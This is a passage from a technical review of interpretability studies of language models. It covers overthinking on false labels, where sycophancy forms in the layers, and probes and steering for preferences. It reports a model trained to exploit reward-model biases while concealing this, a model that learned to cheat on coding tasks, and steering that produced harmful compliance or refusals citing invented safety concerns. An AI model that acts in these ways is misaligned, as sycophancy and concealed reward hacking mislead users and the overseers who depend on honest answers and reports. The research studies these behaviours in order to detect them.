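Stopping at layer 16 recovered about 10 points on misleading prompts and lost 1.5 points on good ones. But the two kinds of prompt were still 16 points apart, so more than half of the full model's gap was already present at layer 16. The benefit also varied between models. It was 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 points in GPT-NeoX, the latter within the margin of error. In Llama 2 7B, stopping at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

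These accuracies are calibrated, so with two labels, an answer counts as correct if the right label's probability is above its own median for the dataset. This removes any fixed preference for one label, but the figures therefore do not describe a model that stops at layer 16 and outputs its top-ranked label. Without calibration, early layers did no better than chance on some datasets, though stopping early still often helped. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy rose and then fell with 10 of 15 prompt formats, but not with four others.

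Another test suggests that the better early answers come from what the model learned in training. Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", whose meaning the model can learn only from the examples. With these labels, stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy when the examples were false.

Removing late attention had almost the same effect as removing whole layers, so the researchers looked for the responsible attention heads among those that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current input. If the prompt labels "tomato" and "garlic" as sports, such a head, which the researchers call a false induction head, attends to those labels when the model reaches "beet" and raises the score of "sport". Zeroing five of these heads in GPT-J reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by an average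 of 39% and lowered accuracy on correct prompts by 1.3 points. The researchers had selected the heads on a separate toy task, so the effect does not come from fitting the choice to the test data. Most of the gap remained, and when only half the labels were false, the reduction was 15%.

Belrose and colleagues later reproduced overthinking with the tuned lens, including in BLOOM, where the logit lens often returns the input word.

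In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with one false example among several correct ones. One task was to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, and another was to learn the meanings of invented words. The false example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 at worst. When it changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong on the arithmetic task, the new answer matched the false example's operation 81% of the time.

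Linear probes detected both the correct and the false rule from the early and middle layers on, but the logit lens gave neither much probability until late layers. At the last layer shown, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the false one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and 0.00 without the false example. On average, the correct rule stayed ahead wherever either had appreciable probability. This looks more like two rules gaining strength together than a right answer that leads and is then overtaken. The comparison with the earlier work is loose, though, because Jiao and colleagues chose tasks that models cannot do from training alone, and changed the prompt for the lens so that it asked for the rule instead of the result.

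Masking 5 to 10 attention heads that reacted strongly to the false example improved performance by up to 11% in relative terms, but by no more than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

### A wrong opinion from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the decision score, measured it in seven models of 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, most from different developers. Before questions from MMLU, they put a user opinion that was always wrong, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

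This rate overstates how often an opinion displaces a right answer. It includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and a model that guessed at random would agree 25% of the time. Three of the seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) are base models without chat training and may just be repeating a letter from the prompt. High agreement in such models is not unusual. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found substantial sycophancy in three open models before any training on human preferences.

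The user's claimed expertise made little difference. Agreement varied by 3 to 7 points across expertise levels, and in most models it was slightly lower for a self-described expert than for a beginner. Attributing the opinion to someone else had a larger effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, agreement fell from 45.8% to 35.3% when the prompt referred to the expert as "they" instead of "I".

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to compute decision scores at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and find where the user's opinion takes effect. Up to about layer 10, the right answer and the user's answer had similar scores whether or not the prompt included the opinion. The scores separated between layers 16 and 19, where the right answer scored higher if the prompt had no opinion and the user's answer scored higher if it did. In Qwen2.5 7B, the shift came around layer 22.

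### Whether the opinion overrides an answer

When the user has stated an opinion, the right answer never gains a strong lead in Wang and colleagues' curve. They acknowledge this, and write that opinions prevent a preference based on facts from emerging. That fits the data better than their phrase "structural override of learned knowledge", which implies that the model first settled on the right answer. The run without an opinion shows that the model can reach the right answer from the question alone, but it may not have done so in the run with an opinion.

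However, an average curve cannot rule out an override on individual questions. Suppose the right answer leads strongly at layer 17 on half the questions and then falls behind, while on the other half it scores lowest throughout. The average at layer 17 would look as if the model had no preference. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the right answer led and then fell behind on individual questions. Such a count could also mislead, because the decision score gives the top option a 1 however small its lead.

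They also propose that sycophancy develops in two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representations. As evidence, they use the KL divergence between the logit lens's distributions for the two prompts, which stayed negligible in Llama until the last third of the network. They write that the divergence peaks near layer 23, a few layers after the preference shifts. In their patching experiment, however, they take layer 32 as the peak, and a similar plot comparing first-person and third-person opinions also peaks at the final layer.

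Wherever the peak lies, the delay could come from the choice of measures. For example, if the plain prompt gave A a probability of 80% and B 10%, and the user's opinion reversed the two, the divergence would be 1.46 nats. If all four options were a thousand times less probable, as they can be at a layer that mostly predicts other tokens, the divergence would be only 0.0015 nats, but the decision scores would be the same. A preference that formed at layer 19 would therefore barely affect the divergence until the answer letters became more probable, so the delay could occur without a second stage.

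Wang and colleagues tested whether the late layers cause sycophancy by swapping hidden states at layer 32, which they took as the peak, between a plain run and a run with a user's opinion. Copying the state from the plain run into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying in the opposite direction raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so replacing the state there amounts to replacing the output. The 47% is consistent with this explanation, since Llama agreed 46 to 49% of the time when users stated an opinion and claimed some level of expertise. The experiment therefore cannot show at which layer the opinion takes effect.

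### Patching every layer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched the same Llama model one layer at a time. They kept only the MMLU science questions that the model answered correctly alone and wrongly after the user's opinion, which excludes questions it would have missed anyway. The logit lens with a restricted softmax gave every option a probability near 25% through layer 16. After that, the probability rose sharply for the right answer in the plain run and for the user's answer in the opinion run. The split that Wang and colleagues found therefore also appears in a measure that retains the strength of the preference.

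The researchers then copied the last position's hidden state from the plain run into the opinion run and measured how far the original answer recovered:

$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the user's answer. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. As a control, they used a prompt without an opinion in which two options had exchanged letters, so that a correct answer also required a different letter.

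Patching had almost no effect before layer 17 in the control, but in the opinion run the effect began around layer 12. By then, the state at the last position already contains something from the opinion that will influence the answer, although the logit lens shows no preference until five layers later.

A small set of attention heads before layer 17 carries the user's opinion. Probes on the outputs of these heads could identify the user's answer but not reliably the right one. Later heads retrieve an answer from the list of options. Their outputs encoded the right answer when the prompt contained no opinion, but the user's answer when it did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion arrives first and changes which answer the later heads retrieve. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In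 Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

They found a different mechanism when the user only asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, in which other heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one. "Suppressed" is apt here because the model had already written the right answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied similar reversals in two small models and also traced them to a few attention heads, which attend strongly to the user's expression of doubt. Adjusting those heads in Gemma 3 4B raised accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%. Adjusting the residual stream raised it only to 46.9%, although a probe there could detect sycophancy with over 99% accuracy.

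### When the model reasons in writing first

All these experiments on stated opinions required an immediate answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning. It used about 3,000 questions with a right answer and about 3,000 without one, such as moral dilemmas. The wrong opinion came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often three open models adopted the wrong opinion on questions they had answered correctly without it.

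| Model | User, immediate answer | User, after reasoning | Professor, immediate answer | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |

Written reasoning reduced agreement with the user in all three models, but in Claude 3.5 Sonnet it raised agreement from 8.1% to 17.2%. Lower agreement did not always mean that a model returned to its original answer. Llama switched to an option that was neither its original answer nor the user's in about 4% of cases without reasoning and 31% with it.

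The professor's strong effect on Qwen seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that experts mentioned in the third person persuade less. The wording may explain the difference. In Feng and colleagues' prompt, the user added "but I'm curious what you think", which invites disagreement, while the professor's suggestion included no such invitation.

Feng and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each of the three models. They ended the prompt with "Therefore, the best answer is (" and measured the logit difference between the answer the model gave without a user opinion in the prompt and the sycophantic answer, with positive values favouring the original answer. Without an opinion, the difference was close to zero in early and middle layers and then rose steeply. When the prompt included an opinion, the last layer already favoured the sycophantic answer before the model had written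 anything. Adding just the instruction to think step by step moved the difference back towards the original answer.

To track the model's preference during reasoning, they cut each reasoning text into ten equal parts, inserted the same answer phrase after each part and read every layer again. This shows which answer the model would favour if it had to stop reasoning at that point. They sorted the cases into four groups by whether the model adopted the opinion only when answering immediately, only after reasoning, both times or neither time. When the user gave an opinion on questions with a right answer, reasoning removed Llama's agreement in 165 cases and introduced it in 69. The figures were 332 and 26 for Qwen, and 147 and 89 for Gemma.

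The gap moved steadily towards the original answer when reasoning removed the model's agreement with the user's opinion, and steadily away from it when reasoning introduced that agreement. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt. Part of this result follows from how the cases were sorted, because a case with a sycophantic immediate answer and a non-sycophantic final answer must change somewhere in between. The gradual slope is also an average, so individual cases may have changed abruptly. The cases in which the model agreed with the opinion both times are more informative, because the gap could have stayed constant but instead moved further towards the sycophantic answer.

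The written text often did not show these changes. When reasoning removed the agreement with the user, the text usually did not mention the user's opinion. In sycophantic answers to questions with a right answer, the most common flaw was that the text supported another option, or none, and then concluded with the user's answer. If the preference had been moving towards the user's answer all along, the stated arguments did not cause this shift.

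### How the tuned lens affects the early layers

Feng and colleagues chose the tuned lens because the logit lens can misread early layers. But the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it can show a likely answer before the model has computed it. The user's opinion is an easy clue, since the prompt names a letter and calls it the answer, and a linear map might use it to predict that letter. An early preference for the user's answer could then mean only that the state contains the opinion, as Chen and colleagues' patching suggests it does from about layer 12 in Llama. This would make the lens more sensitive to the opinion's arrival but less reliable for telling when the model settles on an answer.

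The prompts without an opinion are a partial check. On these prompts, the gap stayed near zero until the later layers, so the lens did not predict the model's final answer early. The check is only partial because the model needs some computation to reach that answer, whereas it only has to copy the user's letter. A prompt that names the same letter without endorsing it, such as "I doubt that the answer is B", would be a stricter control.

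The lens's constant term is less of a concern because its effect largely cancels in a comparison of the same two letters with and without reasoning.

Feng and colleagues' main conclusion does not depend on the lens, because the model's own logits at the last layer are enough to measure both its initial lean towards the user's answer and the changes during reasoning. The lens only adds an estimate of how deep in the network the preference forms at each step.

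Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, reached a similar conclusion with repeated sampling and linear probes instead of a lens. Duszenko tested four models trained to reason in writing on science questions that they usually answered correctly without pressure. The user first mentioned a personal connection to the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model complete it 20 times, and measured how much each sentence changed the share of correct final answers. A sentence that lowered this share by at least 50 percentage points counted as a sycophantic anchor.

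In one example, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed a grandmother's village and suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the events that occur at the edges of tectonic plates. The odds favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, by about 220 to 1 until the fifth sentence, which referred to the tsunami. They then favoured the user's answer by 11 to 1.

In an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, 87% of sycophantic texts had at least one such anchor, while only 13% of correct texts had a sentence that raised accuracy as much. Duszenko takes this to mean that sycophancy, unlike correct reasoning, depends on single sentences. But a text that starts with a 90% chance of ending correctly cannot gain 50 points, which accounts for some of the difference. The study also reports 1,462 anchors in 101 sycophantic texts, or about 14 each, which is puzzling because accuracy cannot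 fall by 50 points 14 times unless it recovers in between.

Duszenko also trained linear probes on hidden states from the last quarter of the layers. The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer with 74 to 85% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Duszenko ran further probes on the end of the prompt and on the words leading up to each anchor, and concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not settle it in advance.

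The anchors were most common 5 to 15% of the way through the reasoning. If that holds more widely, the choice is not yet fixed when the model starts writing but often becomes fixed early, and much of the text that follows justifies it.

### Comparing the three explanations

False labels provide the strongest evidence that an answer can form and then be suppressed. GPT-J's accuracy fell by 10 points between layer 16 and the output, so the readout changed from right to wrong on at least a tenth of the inputs. Removing late attention prevented most of that fall. The rest of the accuracy loss from false labels was already present at layer 16, and the same data give no sign that it involved right answers that were later lost.

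Stated opinions fit the second explanation better, but only at the last position. In Feng and colleagues' prompts, the opinion comes after the question and the options, so it cannot change their hidden states or remove any information those states contain about the right answer. They may well contain some, since Wong and colleagues' probes could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option. If so, the opinion would stop the answer from reaching the last position without removing it from the network. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, where it could also change how the model processes the options.

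The answer format might explain why false labels and opinions look so different. A label such as "Positive" has a meaning of its own, so a middle layer can favour it as soon as the model has judged the sentence. A letter such as B becomes readable only after the model has matched an answer to its place in the list, which happens around layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B. By then, information about the user's opinion has been at the last position for about five layers. If the model had briefly favoured the right answer's content, a plot of the four letters would not show it. Chen and colleagues found that mostly the same early heads carry the opinion in trivia questions without answer letters. Applying the lens to such questions and tracking the words of the right answer at each layer would test more fairly whether that answer ever forms.

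## Looking for the model's own preferences in its hidden states

When a user's wrong opinion raises the score of "B", the model's answer preference has changed, but this is little evidence of which outcomes the model would choose for itself. To study these evaluative preferences, researchers have to start from the model's choices. They then look for traces of those choices in hidden states, either by decoding the states into words or by training linear probes to predict what the model will choose.

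### Making Claude choose the option it rejected

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of "world states" with no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They kept the pairs on which it expressed a clear preference. They then prefilled its reply, writing an opening that chose the option it had rejected and letting the model continue.

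Immediately after the words "Option A" or "Option B", they read the hidden state with the Jacobian lens. The token "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly. It was much weaker in the base model (the version before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant) when that model read the same prefills. It was also much weaker in Sonnet 4.5 under three control conditions:

- The reply opened with the option that the model preferred.
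- The reply attributed an implausible preference to someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who chose higher food costs.
- The reply opened with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city.

The model's text showed almost no sign of this conflict. In 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its reply. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only wrote that it had no preferences. After the factual errors and the implausible third-person choices, by contrast, it corrected itself or ended its reply nearly every time and argued for the prefilled option in only 3% of cases.

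### What "BUT" could mean

Gurnee and colleagues interpret "BUT" as an internal objection that the model does not state. The control supports this, because "BUT" was weak when the researchers wrote an opening for the model's preferred option, using the same questions and format. The control also makes it less likely that "BUT" only anticipates a later "but" in the argument. The Jacobian lens picks up words that may come later, and arguments about questions with no right answer are likely to contain "but". However, the model would presumably qualify its arguments for its preferred option too, so "BUT" should have been strong in the control as well. A useful further test would be whether "BUT" is stronger when the model had chosen the other option more consistently, as it should be if it expresses an objection.

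"BUT" could instead be a general signal of conflict between the text and what the model would have written. Words such as "false", "despite" and "although" look like such a signal, because they appeared after the factual and third-person errors as well as after the rejected options, in both the base model and Sonnet 4.5. "BUT" did not follow this pattern. However, the model usually corrected the errors and almost never corrected the rejected options, so "BUT" might mark any conflict that the model is going to leave uncorrected. Researchers could check this by telling the model to continue from a wrong capital city without correcting it.

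The model might also have recognised that it did not write the opening. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this ability in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using choices between two options on which models had shown consistent views. They found that frontier models have it to a substantial degree. The wrong capital city counts against this being the full explanation, since Sonnet 4.5 would presumably recognise that it did not write that opening either.

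A third reading is that post-training taught the model to detect departures from the Assistant, the helpful character it normally plays. The comparison with the base model fits this reading, and so does a separate result from Sonnet 4.5. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens at the marker that opens the reply when a prompt told the model to play one of 40 other characters, or when a long conversation had drifted away from Claude's usual behaviour. This did not happen when the model was playing Claude, or in the base model.

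But the base-model comparison cannot show whether "BUT" marks an objection or a departure from character. The researchers measured the preferences in Sonnet 4.5, and the base model may not share them, in which case it had nothing to object to. A fairer control would measure the base model's choices and use prefills that contradict them. The two readings also overlap if the preferences belong to the Assistant character. One way to separate them would be to give the model a persona with the opposite preferences and see whether "BUT" appears when the prefill contradicts the persona or the Assistant.

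*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* warns that post-hoc analysis of results like these is easy to overinterpret. "BUT" is one token in a very large vocabulary, so a replication would be stronger evidence if researchers specified that token in advance.

### A hidden objective that appears as two words

Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model whose hidden objective they knew. Its developers had trained it to believe that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, have fixed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

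The three kinds of prompt were neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on one of the biases, such as a recipe for banana bread, and questions about the model itself. At the start of the reply, the Jacobian lens consistently placed "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 tokens for all three kinds, most often for requests that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared for any prompt in a baseline model that had not learned the objective, so they are not just part of how an assistant begins a reply. The logit lens found neither word in the model with the hidden objective, even at the same positions.

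Most of the other top tokens were ordinary, such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant". The researchers knew what to look for, and someone who didn't might have overlooked "bias" in a list of 25. The tokens also don't show what the model prefers. A model might have "reward" in its readout because it seeks reward or because it has learned a lot about reward models.

A related experiment suggests that training a model on documents about cheating can be enough to make words about deception appear in the readout. Another group had trained a model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, during which it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues gave it ordinary coding requests and forced its reply to begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed tokens such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These were already prominent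 after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating. Reinforcement learning made them stronger and later safety training weakened them, so the readout was also sensitive to training that changed the model's behaviour.

### Probes trained on the model's choices

A linear probe can give a preference a sign and a size, provided that the researcher has measured it by other means. Gilg and colleagues used 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. To turn a model's choices between pairs of tasks, shown in random order, into utilities, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each task a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so that

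$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have mean utilities of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92% of the time.

The probe predicts a task's mean utility from the hidden state at the end of the user's message. On held-out tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 122B. On new topics, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about but does not make the choices, did worse, especially on new topics. A task's topic therefore does not fully explain the probe's accuracy.

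Utilities became readable gradually, without the sudden jump seen in the ranks of answer letters in Qwen3. In Gemma, the correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2, levelled off between layers 26 and 35, and then declined slowly. Representational drift affects these probes too. From about layer 26 on, probes from different layers pointed in similar directions, but these were almost perpendicular to the directions of the early probes, so a probe trained on an early layer predicted poorly on a late one.

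A probe's accuracy at a layer also does not show that the model's choice still depends on the state there. Gilg and colleagues replaced the state at the end of the user's message with one from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. The swap had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. Yet a probe could still predict the utilities well beyond that point.

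This state partly encodes a position in the list rather than a preference for a task. In a further test with replacements at every layer, 84% of choices flipped when both prompts contained the same two tasks, and 31% still flipped when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. In the unrelated cases, the transplanted state must have favoured a position, whatever task was there.

### What changes with the persona

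A probe that gives harmful tasks low scores might be detecting harm instead of preference. To separate the two, Gilg and colleagues used a persona prompt that told the model it was a cruel man who enjoyed suffering. They prefilled replies that carried out 500 harmful requests and 500 benign requests on matching topics. With Gemma in its default Assistant role, the probe scored the benign replies higher by an average of 4.52 points. Under the persona prompt, it scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15 points. The text-encoder probe scored the benign replies higher in both cases, by 3.23 points in the default role and 1.01 under the persona prompt.

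This is good evidence that the probe responds to the model's current evaluation of a task, though the reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the prefilled reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap narrowed without reversing. A more tightly controlled test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to express either love or dislike of an activity. Of 50 tasks, the one that matched the activity had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

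Probes also transfer from one persona to another, but only weakly in the hardest case, the evil persona, whose utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. When the Assistant's probe was applied to hidden states from the evil persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. This is better than the Assistant's own utilities would have predicted, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Across 30 pairs of other personas, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona in use and 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. A probe's predictions can therefore reflect the preferences of the persona it was trained on more than those of the persona in use.

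Results were mixed when the persona came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Transfer beat the baseline for eleven fine-tuned characters in Llama 3.1 8B. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, a probe trained on the Assistant and tested on the sadist had a correlation of −0.10, and one trained on the sadist and tested on the Assistant had +0.05. Probes trained and tested on the same version reached 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. If fine-tuning changes what a model prefers, a probe trained beforehand may fail to detect the change.

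These findings complicate the idea of a model's own preferences. If a single agent lay behind every persona, one might expect the probes' errors to lean towards the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues checked this and found that the errors leaned about equally towards several personas' preferences, including the Assistant's.

### Steering with the preference direction

Gilg and colleagues also steered the model by adding the probe's weight vector to its hidden states while it ran. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the average length of the hidden state, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect. Steering also worked under the other personas, and could make the evil persona choose a benign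 task.

Steering hardly affected Qwen, although its probe was more accurate. In a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering at a strength of 5% changed the probability by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Strengths of up to 200% changed it by no more than 0.17. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it in every model tested, so an accurate probe need not provide an effective steering direction. Qwen's architecture may also contribute, since it sends each token through only some of its feed-forward components.

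Removing the direction from every token's hidden state left 98 to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. Strangely, removing a random direction did more damage, leaving 75 to 96% of choices unchanged. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the random directions overlapped with other directions the model uses. The few very large entries in hidden states might contribute, since almost any random direction overlaps with them.

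The direction may also represent something broader than a preference between tasks. The probe gave true statements higher scores than false ones. When the researchers added the vector to all tokens, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. When they subtracted it, Gemma refused some harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. A general representation of "good" or "acceptable" would fit these results just as well as a ranking of tasks.

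*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) measures a model's choices instead of interpreting a readout. The researchers steered a model towards a pattern associated with good or bad states while it dealt with one of two otherwise meaningless zones, switched the steering off, and let it choose between the zones. Stronger steering shifted the choice further, even when the visible text was identical and only the stored keys and values differed. The effect was almost absent in a base model and emerged during training on preferences. This fits the weakness of "BUT" in the base version of Claude, though neither result shows that the model feels anything.

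### A probe for human preferences

What a probe measures depends on whose preferences it was trained to predict. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a model's hidden states reveal which of two replies a person had preferred. Success would show that the model represents features that matter to people, but not that it prefers the same reply, because the model never chose between them.

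The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The two conversations in each pair were identical except for the final reply. A linear probe on hidden states averaged over up to 384 tokens identified the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 test pairs. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. Always choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time.

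The first version of the study had reported 95.2% for a trained evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. The evaluator read both replies and gave a positive score $s$ if it favoured the first. Its training examples came in random order, but every test put the preferred reply first. When Kirin repeated the test, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. For about three quarters of the pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first. With $c$ for the preferred reply and $r$ for the rejected one, its score has two parts:

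$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(c,r) - s(r,c)], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(c,r) + s(r,c)].$$

If the scores in the two orders are 1.5 and 1.1, the content part is 0.2 and the order part is 1.3. The evaluator favours whichever reply comes first, mostly because of its position. Using the content part alone, the evaluator was right 64.7% of the time. Kirin's original check found a strong negative correlation between the scores in the two orders. But adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the check could not detect this position bias.

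The linear probe had a different problem. Kirin had built its dataset from the difference $\Delta$ between the two hidden states and from $-\Delta$ with the opposite label, then split these examples at random into training and test sets. Many test examples were therefore negated copies of training examples. Since $w^\top(-\Delta) = -w^\top\Delta$ for any probe weights $w$, a probe that classified a training example correctly also classified its negated copy correctly.

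The same mistake led to an accuracy of only 21.75% for a probe that classified replies one at a time. The probe had learned to recognise individual conversations, so it tended to give a test reply the same label as its partner in the training set, but paired replies always have opposite labels. Kirin had taken the low accuracy as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies, a claim the current version withdraws.

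The second version kept each pair together but cut off the end of long conversations, where the replies differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and another 34 were already identical. Counting all 649 as errors lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 56.5%.

### Words and probe scores can disagree

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with linear probes for properties of text. When they showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also used a probe for Python code, after removing the part of its direction that the lens can read. Its score barely changed in response to the instruction, but did change for real Python code. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense raised a tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

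The lens could likewise miss a utility that guides a model's choices, if that utility never appears as a word, or show an evaluative word because the prompt brought it up. The lens needs no labels, so it can reveal a concept that nobody thought to test for, as "BUT" may have been. However, its list of words does not show who prefers what, or how strongly. A probe gives each option a score that researchers can check against actual choices, but the score covers only the preference that the probe's labels define. It can also rely on anything that correlates with those labels.

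The two methods can also work together, because the Jacobian lens can decode any direction in the residual stream, including a probe's weight vector. Decoding Gemma's preference direction could help show whether it is closer to "good", "safe" or "willing".

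## Whether the model uses what the readout shows

A researcher may decode a hidden state and find "Spanish", or find that option A is ahead. The researcher may then want to draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the information can be decoded at that layer, that the model uses it to produce its output, or that the readout covers whatever else the output depends on.

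*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which the same word was readable in every task but mattered for only some of them. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages in languages the text never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high in the Jacobian lens whatever the task. They then swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the text.

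A model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of roughly fixed width and broke its own lines at about the right column. It must have kept some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the length, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect the line breaks.

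### What an intervention can establish

Activation patching replaces a whole hidden state, so a change in the output shows that something in the state matters, but that something may not be what the lens displayed. In the sycophancy experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, patching had an effect about five layers before the lens showed any preference.

Ablation removes one direction from the state. If the output changes, this suggests the model used that direction, but the removal may instead have produced a state unlike those the later layers normally receive. Making a change of the same size along a random direction is a useful check for this.

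Swapping one concept for another is a more specific test, because general damage might stop a model from saying that a spider has 8 legs but is unlikely to make it say 6, the number for an ant. On 50 two-step factual questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap could also change the answer without any reasoning about animals if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. If the overlap were responsible, both swaps should work at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

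A failed swap is harder to interpret. The researchers applied identical swaps to prompts that asked for different facts, such as a country's capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps put the matching answer first, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that the lens showed only weakly before the swap, especially number words. The model may process small numbers without these directions, or represent them in directions the lens does not find.

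### How later layers can hide an effect

Removing a component that matters can leave the output almost unchanged, because later layers compute their updates from the altered residual stream and may compensate. Suppose an attention head at layer 15 adds 3 to A's logit lead over B, and a later head adds more to that lead whenever it is small. When a researcher removes the layer 15 head, the later head adds 2 more than usual, so the final lead falls by only 1. The researcher can expose this compensation by recording the later head's update in the normal run and holding it at that value during the removal. The lead then falls by the full 3.

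The direct effect is the change with all later updates held fixed, and the total effect is the change when those updates can respond. A total effect smaller than the direct effect suggests that later layers compensated for the change, while a larger one means that they amplified it.

Holding updates fixed does not help if the network stores the same information in two directions, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Compensation or duplication might explain why removing Gilg and colleagues' preference direction hardly changed Gemma's task choices, even though steering along it could reverse them. Alternatively, the model may not normally rely on that direction.

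### Ranking directions by their influence

Swaps test one named concept at a time. Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction to find the directions that matter most to a lens, whatever words they affect. For a function $f$ that turns hidden states into predictions, the influence of a direction $v$ is

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big],$$

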